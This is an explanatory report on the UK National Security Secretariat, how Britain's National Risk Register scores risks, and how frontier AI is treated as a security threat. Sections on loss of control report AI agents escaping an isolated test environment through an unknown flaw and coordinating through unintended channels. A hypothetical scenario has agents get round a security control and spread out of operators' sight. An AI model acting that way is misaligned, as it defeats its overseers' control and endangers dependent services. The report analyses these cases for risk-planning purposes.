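# The UK National Security Secretariat and frontier AI as a security risk

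## The Secretariat and its place in the British government

The National Security Secretariat is a staff of civil servants in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the rest of the British government. It works for the National Security Adviser and the National Security Council (NSC), the cabinet committee on national security. The Cabinet Office's *National Security and Intelligence* page describes its task as coordinating "security and intelligence issues of strategic importance across government".

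Since 2021, British ministers and officials from several bodies have written about advanced AI as a slow pressure on national security, a help to attackers, and a technology that people might lose control of. Much of the Secretariat's own work is secret, so it is easy to credit it with the views and decisions of others.

### The National Security Council

A cabinet committee is a group of ministers whose collective decisions bind the whole government, according to *National security adviser*, an explainer from the Institute for Government, a think tank. David Cameron created the National Security Council (NSC) in May 2010, soon after becoming Prime Minister. Until then, several committees had divided the subject between them, and Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair had both come to prefer small, informal groups of advisers. Civil Service Quarterly's *10 years of the National Security Council*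 (2020) quotes a former senior intelligence official who likened the new committee to "the lights coming on", because it had been hard to tell what ministers were deciding, or whether they were deciding anything. Although the article is the civil service's account of its own work, it leaves open whether the Council had made the country safer. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, a committee of MPs and peers, was harsher in September 2021. It found serious weaknesses in the security machinery, based on the handling of the pandemic and the withdrawal from Afghanistan, according to RUSI's *How to Unlock the National Security Strategy*.

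The Council has dealt with technology before. In 2019 it decided to let the Chinese company Huawei bid for "non-core" parts of the 5G mobile network, and someone leaked the decision to the Daily Telegraph.

### How a question reaches ministers and comes back

In about 2011, the Cabinet Secretary (the head of the civil service) and the first National Security Adviser described the process in a memorandum to a public inquiry, *Statement from Sir Gus O'Donnell and Sir Peter Ricketts*. The Secretariat talks to departments and draws up an agenda for the Prime Minister to approve. Departments write the policy advice, and the Secretariat makes sure that they do. Where an issue is complex or contentious, the Secretariat also sends the Prime Minister its own advice through the National Security Adviser. A weekly meeting of senior officials, NSC (Officials), then prepares the papers. Its members are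 the top civil servants of the departments on the Council, the Chief of the Defence Staff, the heads of the intelligence agencies and the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee.

Ministers usually discussed two subjects at a meeting, with a short presentation on each. The Secretariat records their decisions in the minutes, and the decisions go back to the departments.

Once a decision has been made, it is less clear who ensures that departments carry it out. In the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2025), the MP Mike Martin asked who drives a decision through when it involves four departments. Pat McFadden, then the senior Cabinet Office minister, spoke of "the government apparatus". Matthew Collins, a Deputy National Security Adviser, gave a more exact answer, saying that each Secretary of State delivers their own part and that the Secretariat follows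 up decisions that cross departments. When Martin asked whether that made Collins responsible for driving such decisions, Collins replied that the Prime Minister was responsible for the Council and that the Secretariat provided "advice and updates on delivery". The Secretariat can therefore press departments for progress, but it doesn't seem able to give them orders.

Technology questions are further complicated because they can fall to more than one committee. In the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *Oral evidence* (2021), Stephen Lovegrove, then National Security Adviser, gave cyber security and science and technology as examples of this overlap. The Cabinet Secretary advises on which committee takes what, and Lovegrove saw smoothing out these "rubbing points" as part of the Secretariat's purpose. He added that which committee handled a question mattered less if the right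 people had the right material. That may be true inside government, but the overlap makes it very hard for outsiders to follow how any one question is handled, especially as ministers do not publish the NSC's agendas. The public therefore cannot check how often the NSC has discussed AI.

### What the Secretariat does, and what its neighbours do

Cameron's government formed the Secretariat by merging two Cabinet Office directorates, one for foreign and defence policy and one for intelligence, security and resilience. In about 2011 it had some 195 staff in five teams: foreign and defence policy; strategy and counter-terrorism; security and intelligence; cyber security and information assurance; and civil contingencies (planning for emergencies). Only about 25 people worked on foreign and defence policy. By December 2014 the Secretariat had 180 staff, mostly in London with a few in York, according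 to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *National Security Council* (2014). Many of the staff come from other departments and the armed forces.

The fullest recent description of the Secretariat is in the Cabinet Office's *Guide to the UK National Security Community 2025* (2025), a handbook for officials. Most of the Secretariat's entry concerns coordination: running the Council and its sub-committees, settling disagreements between departments, and challenging policies before they reach ministers. According to the entry, the Secretariat in 2025 also set nuclear deterrence policy, led the National Cyber Strategy, coordinated the response to nationally significant cyber incidents, and screened foreign investment under the National Security and Investment Act. It was also responsible for the UK Integrated Security Fund, worth £1 billion that year. McFadden's remark to the committee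 that the Cabinet Office "does not have programme money" therefore needs some qualification, although much of the fund reaches its projects through other departments.

AI does not appear by name in the Secretariat's entry or in the entry for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which was then responsible for AI policy. DSIT's listed security interests included quantum technologies, semiconductors and "emerging and critical technology". A staff handbook is limited evidence, but it does not support the idea that the Secretariat was the government's AI risk office.

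**The Joint Intelligence Organisation** is the Secretariat's closest neighbour, and the two share a page on the government's website. Its analysts use secret intelligence, diplomatic reporting and open sources to assess what is happening and what may happen next. The most important assessments go to the Joint Intelligence Committee, a group of senior officials, for endorsement. The committee makes no policy recommendations, and its chair is independent of both the agencies that collect intelligence and the officials who use it. Lord Butler's 2004 review of the intelligence on Iraqi weapons stressed the need to keep assessment objective, after intelligence and policy had grown too close. The Joint Intelligence Organisation's forecasts about AI are therefore assessments of what may happen, whereas the Secretariat's papers are part of making policy.

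**The resilience and crisis staff** have moved in and out of the Secretariat. The civil contingencies team was part of it from the start. In 2022 the Cabinet Office divided the team's work, giving preparation and risk reduction to a new Resilience Directorate. The COBR Unit, which manages emergencies, stayed in the National Security Secretariat, according to EPC Resilience, a training body for emergency planners. (COBR is the committee that ministers convene in an emergency, named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms.) The government said in an official update (2023) that the separation gave both tasks more stability and capacity. By January 2026 the two units had merged into a single COBR Directorate so that one director would oversee every phase of a crisis, according to the minister Dan Jarvis in Parallel Parliament's *Emergencies* (2026).

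The **lead department** for a risk is responsible for identifying and assessing it, preparing for it, and leading the response and recovery. The energy department has this duty for power supplies and civil nuclear sites, and the environment department for flooding and plant disease. These are among the many risks in the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's classified assessment of the most serious risks. In an emergency, the lead department's Secretary of State generally chairs COBR, though a Cabinet Office minister or the Prime Minister may do so instead.

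McFadden defended the arrangement by arguing that expertise sits in departments and that copying it at the centre would mean paying for "two sets of everything". The committee worried about gaps. One member, Tanmanjeet Singh Dhesi, had asked the telecoms minister about a coordinated attack on undersea cables, and the minister had replied that preparing for one was "overegging this pudding". Yet the government's 2025 security strategy called for active preparation for a direct threat to the UK homeland, possibly in wartime. McFadden confirmed that DSIT was the "first port of call" on cables, with the Cabinet Office usually stepping in when a crisis needed more than one department. The chair, Matt Western, thought this sounded largely reactive. McFadden and Collins disagreed, citing scenario exercises and joint work with Norway, Finland and the United States. They had a point, but somebody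 at the centre still has to notice and object when a lead department thinks a scenario far-fetched.

### The National Security Adviser

Cameron created the post of National Security Adviser along with the Council. The post merged several older jobs, including those of the Prime Minister's foreign policy adviser and intelligence coordinator. Peter Ricketts, a diplomat, was the first to hold it. One of his successors told the Joint Committee that the National Security Adviser was personal adviser to the Prime Minister, secretary to the Council, and head of the Secretariat.

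Mark Sedwill, who was also Cabinet Secretary for part of the time, promoted a "fusion doctrine" meant to make departments act together. The strategy of those years listed technology, especially cyber threats, among the country's four main security challenges. The emphasis widened after Lovegrove took over in 2021. The Integrated Review, that year's foreign and security policy paper, called for more investment in science and technology, and Lovegrove began building a small strategy team inside the Secretariat.

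The biggest change to the office came with the appointment of Jonathan Powell, formerly Tony Blair's chief of staff, which Keir Starmer's government announced in November 2024. Powell became the first special adviser to do the job. Special advisers are political appointees, and their code of conduct limits what they may do in running the civil service. Boris Johnson had chosen a political figure, David Frost, in 2020, but Frost never took up the post.

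The three parts of the job were therefore divided among different people. Powell advises the Prime Minister and deals with other countries' national security advisers. Since December 2024 the deputies have acted as secretary to the Council. The Cabinet Secretary manages the deputies and the heads of the intelligence agencies, and is the accounting officer for the agencies' money. Collins runs the Secretariat "from an executive perspective" and describes Powell as sitting "on top of that". Even Collins has had trouble describing the arrangement. In July 2025 Collins told the committee that one of the two deputies chaired NSC (Officials), but after reading the transcript wrote to correct the record, saying that Powell did chair some of those meetings, while a deputy acted as secretary to keep within the code.

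Sedwill, by then a member of the committee, asked whether deputies were senior enough for such work. McFadden had seen no sign that Powell's status was a problem.

Every previous national security adviser had given evidence to the Joint Committee, but early in 2025 McFadden refused to let Powell do so in public. He said that, by long practice, special advisers do not appear before select committees. *Tussle over watchdog panel's access to national security adviser* (Dunton, 2025) reports the committee's reply that the government's own rules presume ministers will agree when a committee asks for a named official, including a special adviser. McFadden also declined to share the NSC's agendas and minutes. The committee called this a departure from practice since 2013, while McFadden called non-disclosure a longstanding precedent.

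By July 2025 McFadden had agreed that Powell would give evidence to the committee, but in a private session. The privacy drew separate complaints after the collapse of the prosecution of two men accused of spying for China, both of whom deny it. City AM's *Jonathan Powell urged to answer questions on Chinese spy case in public* reported the demands for an open hearing. The committee's later *Letter to the National Security Adviser relating to the Committee's private meeting* (2025) is dated 11 December.

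Powell has outlasted the Prime Minister who appointed him. According to The Jewish Chronicle's *Burnham backs national security adviser amid row over wife's Palestine Action post* (2026), a social media post by Powell's wife led the Conservatives to ask in October 2026 whether Prime Minister Andy Burnham had confidence in him. Burnham's spokesman called Powell "one of the finest diplomats in our generation".

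### Where technology policy sits

Responsibility for technology has moved twice in five years. In June 2021 Johnson's government set up an Office for Science and Technology Strategy in the Cabinet Office under Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser. The office supported a new committee of ministers on science and technology. It moved to DSIT when Rishi Sunak created the department in February 2023. The Secretariat kept a connection to technology policy, since the 2025 guide lists a Science and Technology Council among the committees the Secretariat supported.

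Burnham became Prime Minister on 20 July 2026 and abolished DSIT the next day. Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026) reported the initial outline, and the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) gave the details on 22 July. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, now the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Telecoms, online safety and disinformation went to the culture department. AI strategy returned to the Cabinet Office, along with the AI Security Institute, which tests frontier AI models. A new AI Taskforce is in an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The Investment Security Unit, which screens foreign investment, moved from the Cabinet Office to the business department.

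Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, found expert opinion divided over the break-up of DSIT. Huxiu's *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, sets out both sides. Greg Clark, a former science minister, and other supporters of the break-up argued that DSIT had focused too much on AI and too little on the research that industry needs. Technology firms replied that the upheaval would distract officials for at least a year, and that coordinating AI work across three departments would be hard. An earlier merged business department took two years to work normally, which supports the firms' short-term concerns.

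The effect on the Secretariat is mixed. The officials who set AI strategy and test frontier models now work in the same department as the Secretariat, which ought to make coordination easier, but those who handle telecoms, disinformation and investment screening work in two other departments. The Cabinet Office's announcement does not put AI strategy or the Institute under the Secretariat. On the UK government's list of committees under Burnham, no minister with science or technology in their title has a standing seat on the NSC, although the Prime Minister can invite others. The Minister for the Cabinet Office, whose department now holds AI strategy, does have a seat.

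## How Britain ranks national risks, and where AI falls

The Cabinet Office also runs the process the government uses to decide which emergencies to prepare for. This produces the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) and a public version, the National Risk Register, meant for emergency planners, businesses and charities. AI has appeared in the register since 2023, but only as an unscored long-term pressure, and the government's emergency plans start from the scored risks.

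### How officials score a risk

Officials begin by writing a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible version of an event once they have ruled out highly unlikely variations. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes the river flooding scenario as a two-week flood in a large urban area, with electricity and telecoms out for several weeks. The scenario is a planning tool, not a forecast. Officials use a representative set of scenarios rather than trying to list every possible disaster. Many emergencies have the same consequences, such as mass casualties or the loss of a vital service, so this set can also prepare the country for events it doesn't include.

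The UK Covid-19 Inquiry criticised this part of the method in its first report, in July 2024. Britain had planned for an influenza pandemic and then faced a different disease. The inquiry wanted officials to assess a range of scenarios for each risk instead of relying on one. They had already made the pandemic scenario more generic in 2023, as the Cabinet Office explained in the web edition of that year's register. According to the Cabinet Office's 2026 progress report, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, pandemic planning now covers all five routes of transmission. The whole method is also under review, including whether to use multiple scenarios, with changes due from 2027. The government seems to have accepted the criticism but has been slow to act on it outside pandemics.

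The next step is to estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within five years for accidents and natural hazards, or within two years for malicious acts, because attackers can change their plans quickly. A House of Lords committee argued in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) that the government should look further ahead and pay more attention to rare catastrophes and to emergencies that set off others. Ministers have since set up a separate process for long-term risks. Jarvis told Parliament in *National Security* (2026) that policy makers are "encouraged" to identify linked and compound risks at every update, which is a fairly weak requirement.

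How officials estimate likelihood depends on the kind of risk. For a flood or an industrial accident, they use data, modelling and expert analysis. For an attack, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of the target, and turn the result into a percentage, according to the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025). Both kinds of risk then go on the same five-point scale, with a separate five-point scale for impact:

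| Score | Likelihood within the period | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

The top likelihood band starts at only 25% because nearly everything in the assessment is fairly unlikely. The bands are wide, so one risk can be several times as likely as another with the same score. Officials assess impact on human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the environment and international order. The most severe consequences determine the overall score.

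Each risk has an owner, normally the lead department for the subject, which scores it. Panels of outside and government experts, each with an independent chair, then challenge the assessment, and officials plot the agreed scores on a matrix of likelihood against impact. Letting owners score their own risks is a weakness if a department plays one down, as the telecoms minister seemed to do with undersea cables. In *Future Proof* (2021), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, proposed a chief risk officer for the whole government as a stronger check. Ministers chose a less powerful Head of Resilience in the Resilience Framework of December 2022. The Cabinet Office has since developed independent panels to examine the country's preparedness for the largest crises, and tried out the idea in December 2025.

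For the most severe risks, the Cabinet Office and the lead department jointly chair "catastrophic risk boards", which can refer problems up to the National Security Council's resilience committee. The Cabinet Office has also written a central plan for each catastrophic risk, with indicative thresholds for taking over the response, according to a UK government update on its reply to the Covid-19 Inquiry.

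None of this guarantees that the country is ready. Severe space weather has long been in the register and had an owner. Yet the National Audit Office's *The UK’s resilience to severe space weather* (2026), an audit by the public spending watchdog, found that the centre of government had an incomplete understanding of how different sectors would respond, and that testing of those sectors' plans had been limited.

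### A cyber attack on data centres

For example, an entry new in 2026 describes a "disruptive and sophisticated" attack on one or more colocation data centres, buildings where many organisations keep their servers. The attackers steal customer information and intellectual property. Disaster recovery takes days or weeks, and restoring the lost information could take years.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports the official likelihood as 5–25%, which scores 4 on the scale although the official label for that range is "highly unlikely". The official impact score is 3, or moderate, which here means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds. New entries for cyber attacks on water infrastructure and on police systems have the same scores.

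AI affects such an entry indirectly. If AI makes attackers more capable, the likelihood ought to rise, and the owner should take that into account at the next update. But the published score is a single figure, so readers cannot tell how much of it is due to AI.

### AI in the published documents, 2022 to 2026

The current treatment of AI dates from the 2022 Resilience Framework, in which the government planned a separate process for chronic risks, the long-term challenges that gradually wear down security or make emergencies worse. The split was largely practical, because emergency planners need scenarios they can rehearse, and officials cannot easily turn a gradual change in society into one.

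Oliver Dowden, then Deputy Prime Minister, launched the next register in August 2023. In its foreword, the UK government said that AI was transforming the world and brought opportunities, "but also a number of risks". The register listed AI among the chronic risks, with possible harms such as disinformation and weaker economic competitiveness. Officials had written and scored a scenario for nuclear miscalculation, but not for AI. Some press coverage gave a more dramatic impression, with AlterNet, an American news site, putting the rise of AI alongside "nuclear miscalculation" among the gravest threats in the register.

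The January 2025 edition kept the same division. It listed 89 acute risks, from wildfires to the loss of every transatlantic telecoms cable, and none was an AI risk. By then the underlying assessment had become "dynamic", meaning officials could revise or add a risk whenever the evidence changed, without waiting for the next full edition.

AI first received its own assessment in July 2025, in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* by the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science. The UK government (2025) published its Resilience Action Plan, a strategy for improving the country's preparedness, in the same month. The analysis covers 26 chronic risks but doesn't score them, because the two offices thought probabilities were poorly suited to such broad and lasting problems. They reviewed the literature, held workshops on possible futures, and mapped how the risks might affect one another.

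The four-page AI entry concentrates on frontier AI. It covers biased decisions, the poisoning of training data, privacy, fraud, child sexual abuse material, job losses, inequality and energy use. A diagram links AI to several other risks, including cyber attacks and the design of biological weapons. The entry also describes a possible AI arms race in the longer term, which would make international agreement on misuse harder. It includes the possibility that AI might advance faster than safety measures, but does not discuss people losing control of an AI system.

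Parts of the entry have also aged quickly. Much of its evidence dates from 2023, and it suggested that frontier AI might lead businesses towards collaboration between people and machines more than full automation. The whole analysis was described as a snapshot, with a new one planned before the end of the current Parliament, which could run until 2029. That timetable may suit soil erosion or an ageing population, but it looks far too slow for AI.

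The Cabinet Office published the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July. In the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), a press release, officials counted seven new risks and linked the new cyber entries to the "rapid increase in the sophistication and proliferation of artificial intelligence". The other additions that officials named that day were:

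- interference in the democratic process
- "digital resilience failure", based on the global IT outage of July 2024
- national disruption to data infrastructure
- disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the gas transmission network

The three cyber attacks bring the count to eight, so the press office may have counted one of them as a revision. Neither AI nor loss of control is among the eight. The 2025 register had 89 risks, and officials removed one (Russian gas supplies) and added seven. That gives the new total of 95, so an unannounced AI entry is unlikely. In the accompanying guide, the UK government still gives "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example of a chronic risk.

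Officials leave some highly sensitive risks out of the public register, so the classified NSRA may include loss of control even though the register does not.

### The argument for leaving loss of control out

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, did not say whether it would. He said the government kept all the risks under review, that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk, and that the Chronic Risks Analysis covered it. He added that DSIT's own AI risk register included loss of control.

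That answer depends on a rule about what the register is for. Jarvis had stated it a few months earlier, in reply to a question about climate tipping points. The register, according to Jarvis (2025), in *Climate Change*, is for "discrete events requiring an emergency response" that are likely to occur over the next two to five years. Put together, the government's argument runs roughly as follows:

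1. The National Risk Register is for discrete emergencies.
2. AI is a continuing, long-term challenge.
3. Continuing, long-term challenges belong in the Chronic Risks Analysis.
4. So AI, including loss of control, belongs there and not in the register.

Officials apply the rule about discrete emergencies rather loosely. The pandemic scenario involves several years of pressure on health and social care, and the new entry on democratic interference includes "deterioration of the online information space", which has no obvious start or end. The rule is still sensible, because a fire service would have little use for a list that included every worrying trend.

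The label "long-term challenge" fits many of AI's effects, such as job losses and biased decisions, but it describes loss of control much less convincingly. In September 2026 the AI minister told Parliament about a series of incidents over the summer at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had gone beyond what their operators intended. One exploited an unknown software flaw to escape from an isolated test environment. In another incident, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days through channels that nobody had meant them to have. These were discrete events, and when the Institute detected its own, it stopped the relevant work and investigated.

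They were not national emergencies, however. All arose in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered, and Narayan said that existing best practice would "almost certainly" have prevented them. He added that the organisations affected had met the cyber security standards in their jurisdictions, so meeting those standards was evidently not enough. The incidents show that loss of control can take the form of an event, but not whether such an event could be large enough for the register.

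The idea that a chronic risk belongs only in the Chronic Risks Analysis is the weakest part of the argument, because the government does not apply it to other risks. Climate change is in the analysis, while floods and heatwaves are in the register. Cyber security is in both. Treating AI the same way would mean keeping the chronic entry and adding an acute scenario to the register. Officials do require the owner of each acute risk to consider how chronic risks affect it, and this works reasonably well when AI helps a human attacker, since the attack already has an entry. But an AI agent acting against its operators' wishes has no obvious entry in the register, and the AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis does not cover it either.

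### Running a loss-of-control incident through the method

In a hypothetical example, which is not an official scenario, a company uses AI agents to maintain software in several British data centres. A security control blocks part of the task, and the agents find a way round it. They spread into other customers' systems and coordinate through channels the company cannot see. Engineers need several days to shut them all down, and hospitals and payment firms lose services in the meantime. Narayan reported something similar to each element of this example except the damage to services.

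The scenario is not especially hard to write, but the method would restrict it. Officials rule out highly unlikely variations, so they might well exclude one in which people never regain control. Relying on a single scenario would be a particular problem here, because a brief failure at one company would need a different plan from a lasting failure across many countries.

The time horizon is harder to choose. No human attacker is involved, which suggests the five-year period used for accidents. But officials use two years for attacks because malicious threats change quickly, and so does AI. According to Narayan, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that pace, the tasks would be about 28 times as long after two years and about 4,000 times as long after five. This is an extrapolation, not a forecast, but it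 suggests that a five-year estimate would be close to guesswork.

Likelihood is the hardest part to assess, because there is no long record of such accidents from which to calculate a rate. The method for attacks offers some help, since the AI Security Institute can measure what models can do and security experts can judge how vulnerable the data centres are. Intent is a problem, because officials would have to estimate how often an agent will pursue a task in ways its operators did not want. Competent experts might put the likelihood at 1–5%, at 5–25% or outside those ranges. Officials accept large uncertainties elsewhere. They give a catastrophic pandemic from an unknown pathogen a likelihood of 5–25%, for example, but they have earlier pandemics to go on.

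Impact would be easier to score. Damage like that of the data-centre attack would score as moderate, while a longer failure affecting power or water could score as significant or catastrophic. The expert panels could challenge these judgements as usual. A low likelihood would not rule the risk out, since the scale includes likelihoods below 0.2%.

The Cabinet Office is the obvious owner of the risk, now that it is responsible for AI strategy. It would then score a risk in an assessment it also runs, so a strong independent chair would be important.

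The method could therefore handle the scenario, though the likelihood score would be very uncertain. The stronger argument for leaving it out is that planners care mainly about consequences. A hospital without its computer systems needs much the same help whether the cause is a criminal, a faulty update or an AI agent, and planning for the new entry on digital resilience failure may already cover most of what is needed.

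There is a lot of truth in this, but the register itself distinguishes between causes when they would need different responses. In 2025 it had separate entries for a physical attack on gas infrastructure, a cyber attack on it and a failure of supply. In an incident caused by AI agents, responders would have to stop the agents while they were still acting, possibly in several countries at once. The government has since moved towards this view. In an October 2026 press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, Cabinet Office officials warned that a major incident involving AI agents could unfold "quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to handle.

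The case for an acute entry looks stronger than the case against, at least since the summer of 2026. DSIT's AI risk register is only a partial substitute. The NSRA goes to local resilience forums (the partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies that plan for emergencies in each area), and its public version goes to businesses and charities. DSIT's register does not give these organisations a scenario to rehearse.

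## AI as an aid to attackers: cyber, biological and information threats

British officials think that in most AI threats, attackers keep the same aims but AI makes their attacks faster, cheaper or possible for more people. For example, criminals can use AI to cut the cost of writing convincing phishing emails, which are fake messages meant to steal a password or plant malicious software. According to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The NCSC is the UK's technical authority on cyber security and part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

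This view of AI can sound too reassuring. When attacks become much cheaper, small councils and firms that attackers once had no reason to target become worth attacking, and defenders who could cope with any single attack may not cope with hundreds.

### AI as a source of national power

In its security strategy, the government at first treated AI mainly as something Britain needed more of. The Integrated Review of March 2021 set the goal of making the country a science and technology "superpower" by 2030. For each important technology, ministers would decide whether to own it, collaborate on it with allies, or secure access to it. The government saw the main danger as falling behind or depending on a rival.

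The National Security and Investment Act 2021 protects the same asset from unwelcome buyers by letting ministers block a deal or attach conditions. When the Act came into force in January 2022, anyone taking more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company in one of 17 sensitive sectors, including AI, had to notify the government and wait for approval. The original AI category covered only AI for identifying or tracking people, objects and events, for advanced robotics, and for cyber security.

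The Integrated Review Refresh of March 2023 followed Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and came a few months after the release of ChatGPT. It kept the ambition to lead in technology and announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The taskforce was initially meant largely to build British capability, but its focus soon shifted to safety and it became what is now the AI Security Institute.

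The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, written by outside reviewers under the former NATO chief George Robertson, called for AI throughout the armed forces, including a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors with weapons by 2027. The National Security Strategy, published the same month, made sovereign and asymmetric capabilities one of its three pillars, meaning strengths that Britain controls itself or that give it an edge over larger opponents. The strategy paid much more attention than the 2021 review to attacks on the UK itself, but still treated AI as a source of power. Detailed official views of what attackers might do with AI are in other documents.

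### The 2023 forecast and how it turned out

The first such public assessment came in October 2023, just before the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* drew on intelligence assessments as well as published research, and did not cover military uses. Its central judgement was that by 2025 generative AI (systems that create text, images, sound or other content) was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones, but would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats. It forecast that digital risks, such as hacking, fraud and child sexual abuse images, would be the most likely and the most harmful.

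The paper used the intelligence profession's "probability yardstick", which assigns a numerical range to each of seven ordinary terms, such as "remote chance" (0–5%). The other six terms appear below, each with a forecast from the paper.

| Term | Meaning | Forecast to 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95–100% | Less skilled attackers manage attacks that were beyond them | Happened |
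| Highly likely | 80–90% | Criminals' use of AI makes scams and fraud more frequent and sophisticated | Happened, though the size of the effect is unclear |
| Likely | 55–75% | Physical risks rise as AI enters infrastructure | Hard to judge |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | AI speeds up related technologies, such as biotechnology | Happened in biology |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | AI fully automates hacking | Came close, but did not happen |
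| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | Open-source models overtake the best commercial ones | Did not happen |

The terms do not carry over neatly to other documents. "Highly unlikely" means 10–20% here but 5–25% in the National Risk Register.

The forecast on automated hacking was a near miss. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model for 80–90% of the work in a spying campaign, with people making a handful of key decisions. The paper did worse on malware, forecasting that criminals would be "less likely" to succeed in using AI to create novel malicious software by 2025. In August of that year Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to build and sell ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, apparently without the skill to write it alone. It is debatable whether those programs were novel enough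 to refute the forecast, which also used a term, "less likely", that isn't on the yardstick.

Overall, the paper has held up well, especially for one written less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. But there are too few outcomes to judge whether its probabilities were right, since an "unlikely" event should still happen about three times in ten. Its forecast that political risks would become as significant as digital ones by 2025 looks wrong for Britain, at least on the evidence of the 2024 election.

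### How the cyber forecasts changed

The National Cyber Strategy 2022, published in December 2021, aimed to keep Britain a leading "cyber power" and treated AI as one of the technologies in which the country should build an advantage. It contained much less about attackers using AI.

*The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which the NCSC published in January 2024, split an attack into stages and estimated how much AI would help three groups of attackers at each stage over two years. The NCSC expected the least skilled group to gain most, in phishing and password theft, though from a low base. All three groups would get better at identifying and stealing valuable data. AI would give skilled attackers minimal help in spreading between computers on a network, and novices none. Using AI to create malware that evades security filters would be harder, because a model would need good examples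 to learn from, but the NCSC saw a realistic possibility that highly capable states had enough of them.

All this assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" during the period. The NCSC advised keeping that assumption under review, since a breakthrough could greatly affect malware and attacks that exploit unknown software flaws.

The NCSC published the next forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, in May 2025. McFadden launched it at the NCSC's annual conference and called it a declassified intelligence assessment, Tech Monitor reported. The forecast dropped the assumption about breakthroughs and warned that technical surprise was likely. Its main concern also shifted from deceiving people to finding flaws in software.

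When a software company announces a flaw and releases a fix, every customer has to install the fix before attackers learn to use the flaw. The time available had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly shrink it further. Defenders could use AI too, but the NCSC saw only a remote chance that all of them would have it by 2027. It therefore expected a "digital divide" between systems that kept pace and a large proportion that did not. Hospitals and water companies with old equipment are an obvious worry because they often cannot update it quickly.

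The same assessment judged fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish unlikely before 2027. Skilled people would have to stay involved.

### What happened in 2026

By the summer, official warnings had become much more urgent. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said AI would transform attack and defence within months, not years. In July the Foreign Secretary, Yvette Cooper, called AI the greatest security challenge of the next decade (The National, *AI poses greatest security challenge of next decade, UK’s Cooper warns*, 2026).

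The incident figures don't show a surge. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) lists 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, of which 337 needed the NCSC's help and 80 were nationally significant, down from 204 the year before. A change in how the agency classifies incidents might explain part of the fall. Most successful attacks still relied on known flaws, stolen passwords and deception. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* that hostile states were behind three-quarters of the attacks on critical infrastructure over a year.

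Horne nevertheless warned in November of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) explains that software companies were finding and fixing far more flaws than before, sometimes hundreds in one update, which suggested that attackers with similar tools could find them too. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. According to the annual review, attackers were highly likely to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. The NCSC also published a third forecast that month, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), covering the period to 2028.

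*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says the NCSC reported on 24 November "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. Many involved "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents search a target for weaknesses, try to exploit them, and adjust after each failure. Security testers had developed such tools to check their clients' defences. The tools are cheap to run and can run continuously, but none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. Burnham said there were more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

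The frameworks are noisy, so investigators can spot them easily, but an attacker who used AI quietly to plan an attack might not appear in these counts. Better detection could explain some of the increase.

The 2025 forecast has held so far, though perhaps only narrowly. The frameworks automate a great deal, but in the NCSC's view they gave the typical attacker no new capability, so they do not amount to the advanced attacks it thought unlikely. But one of the agents in the summer's test incidents found and used an unknown flaw without human direction. By early December the NCSC had published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warned that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

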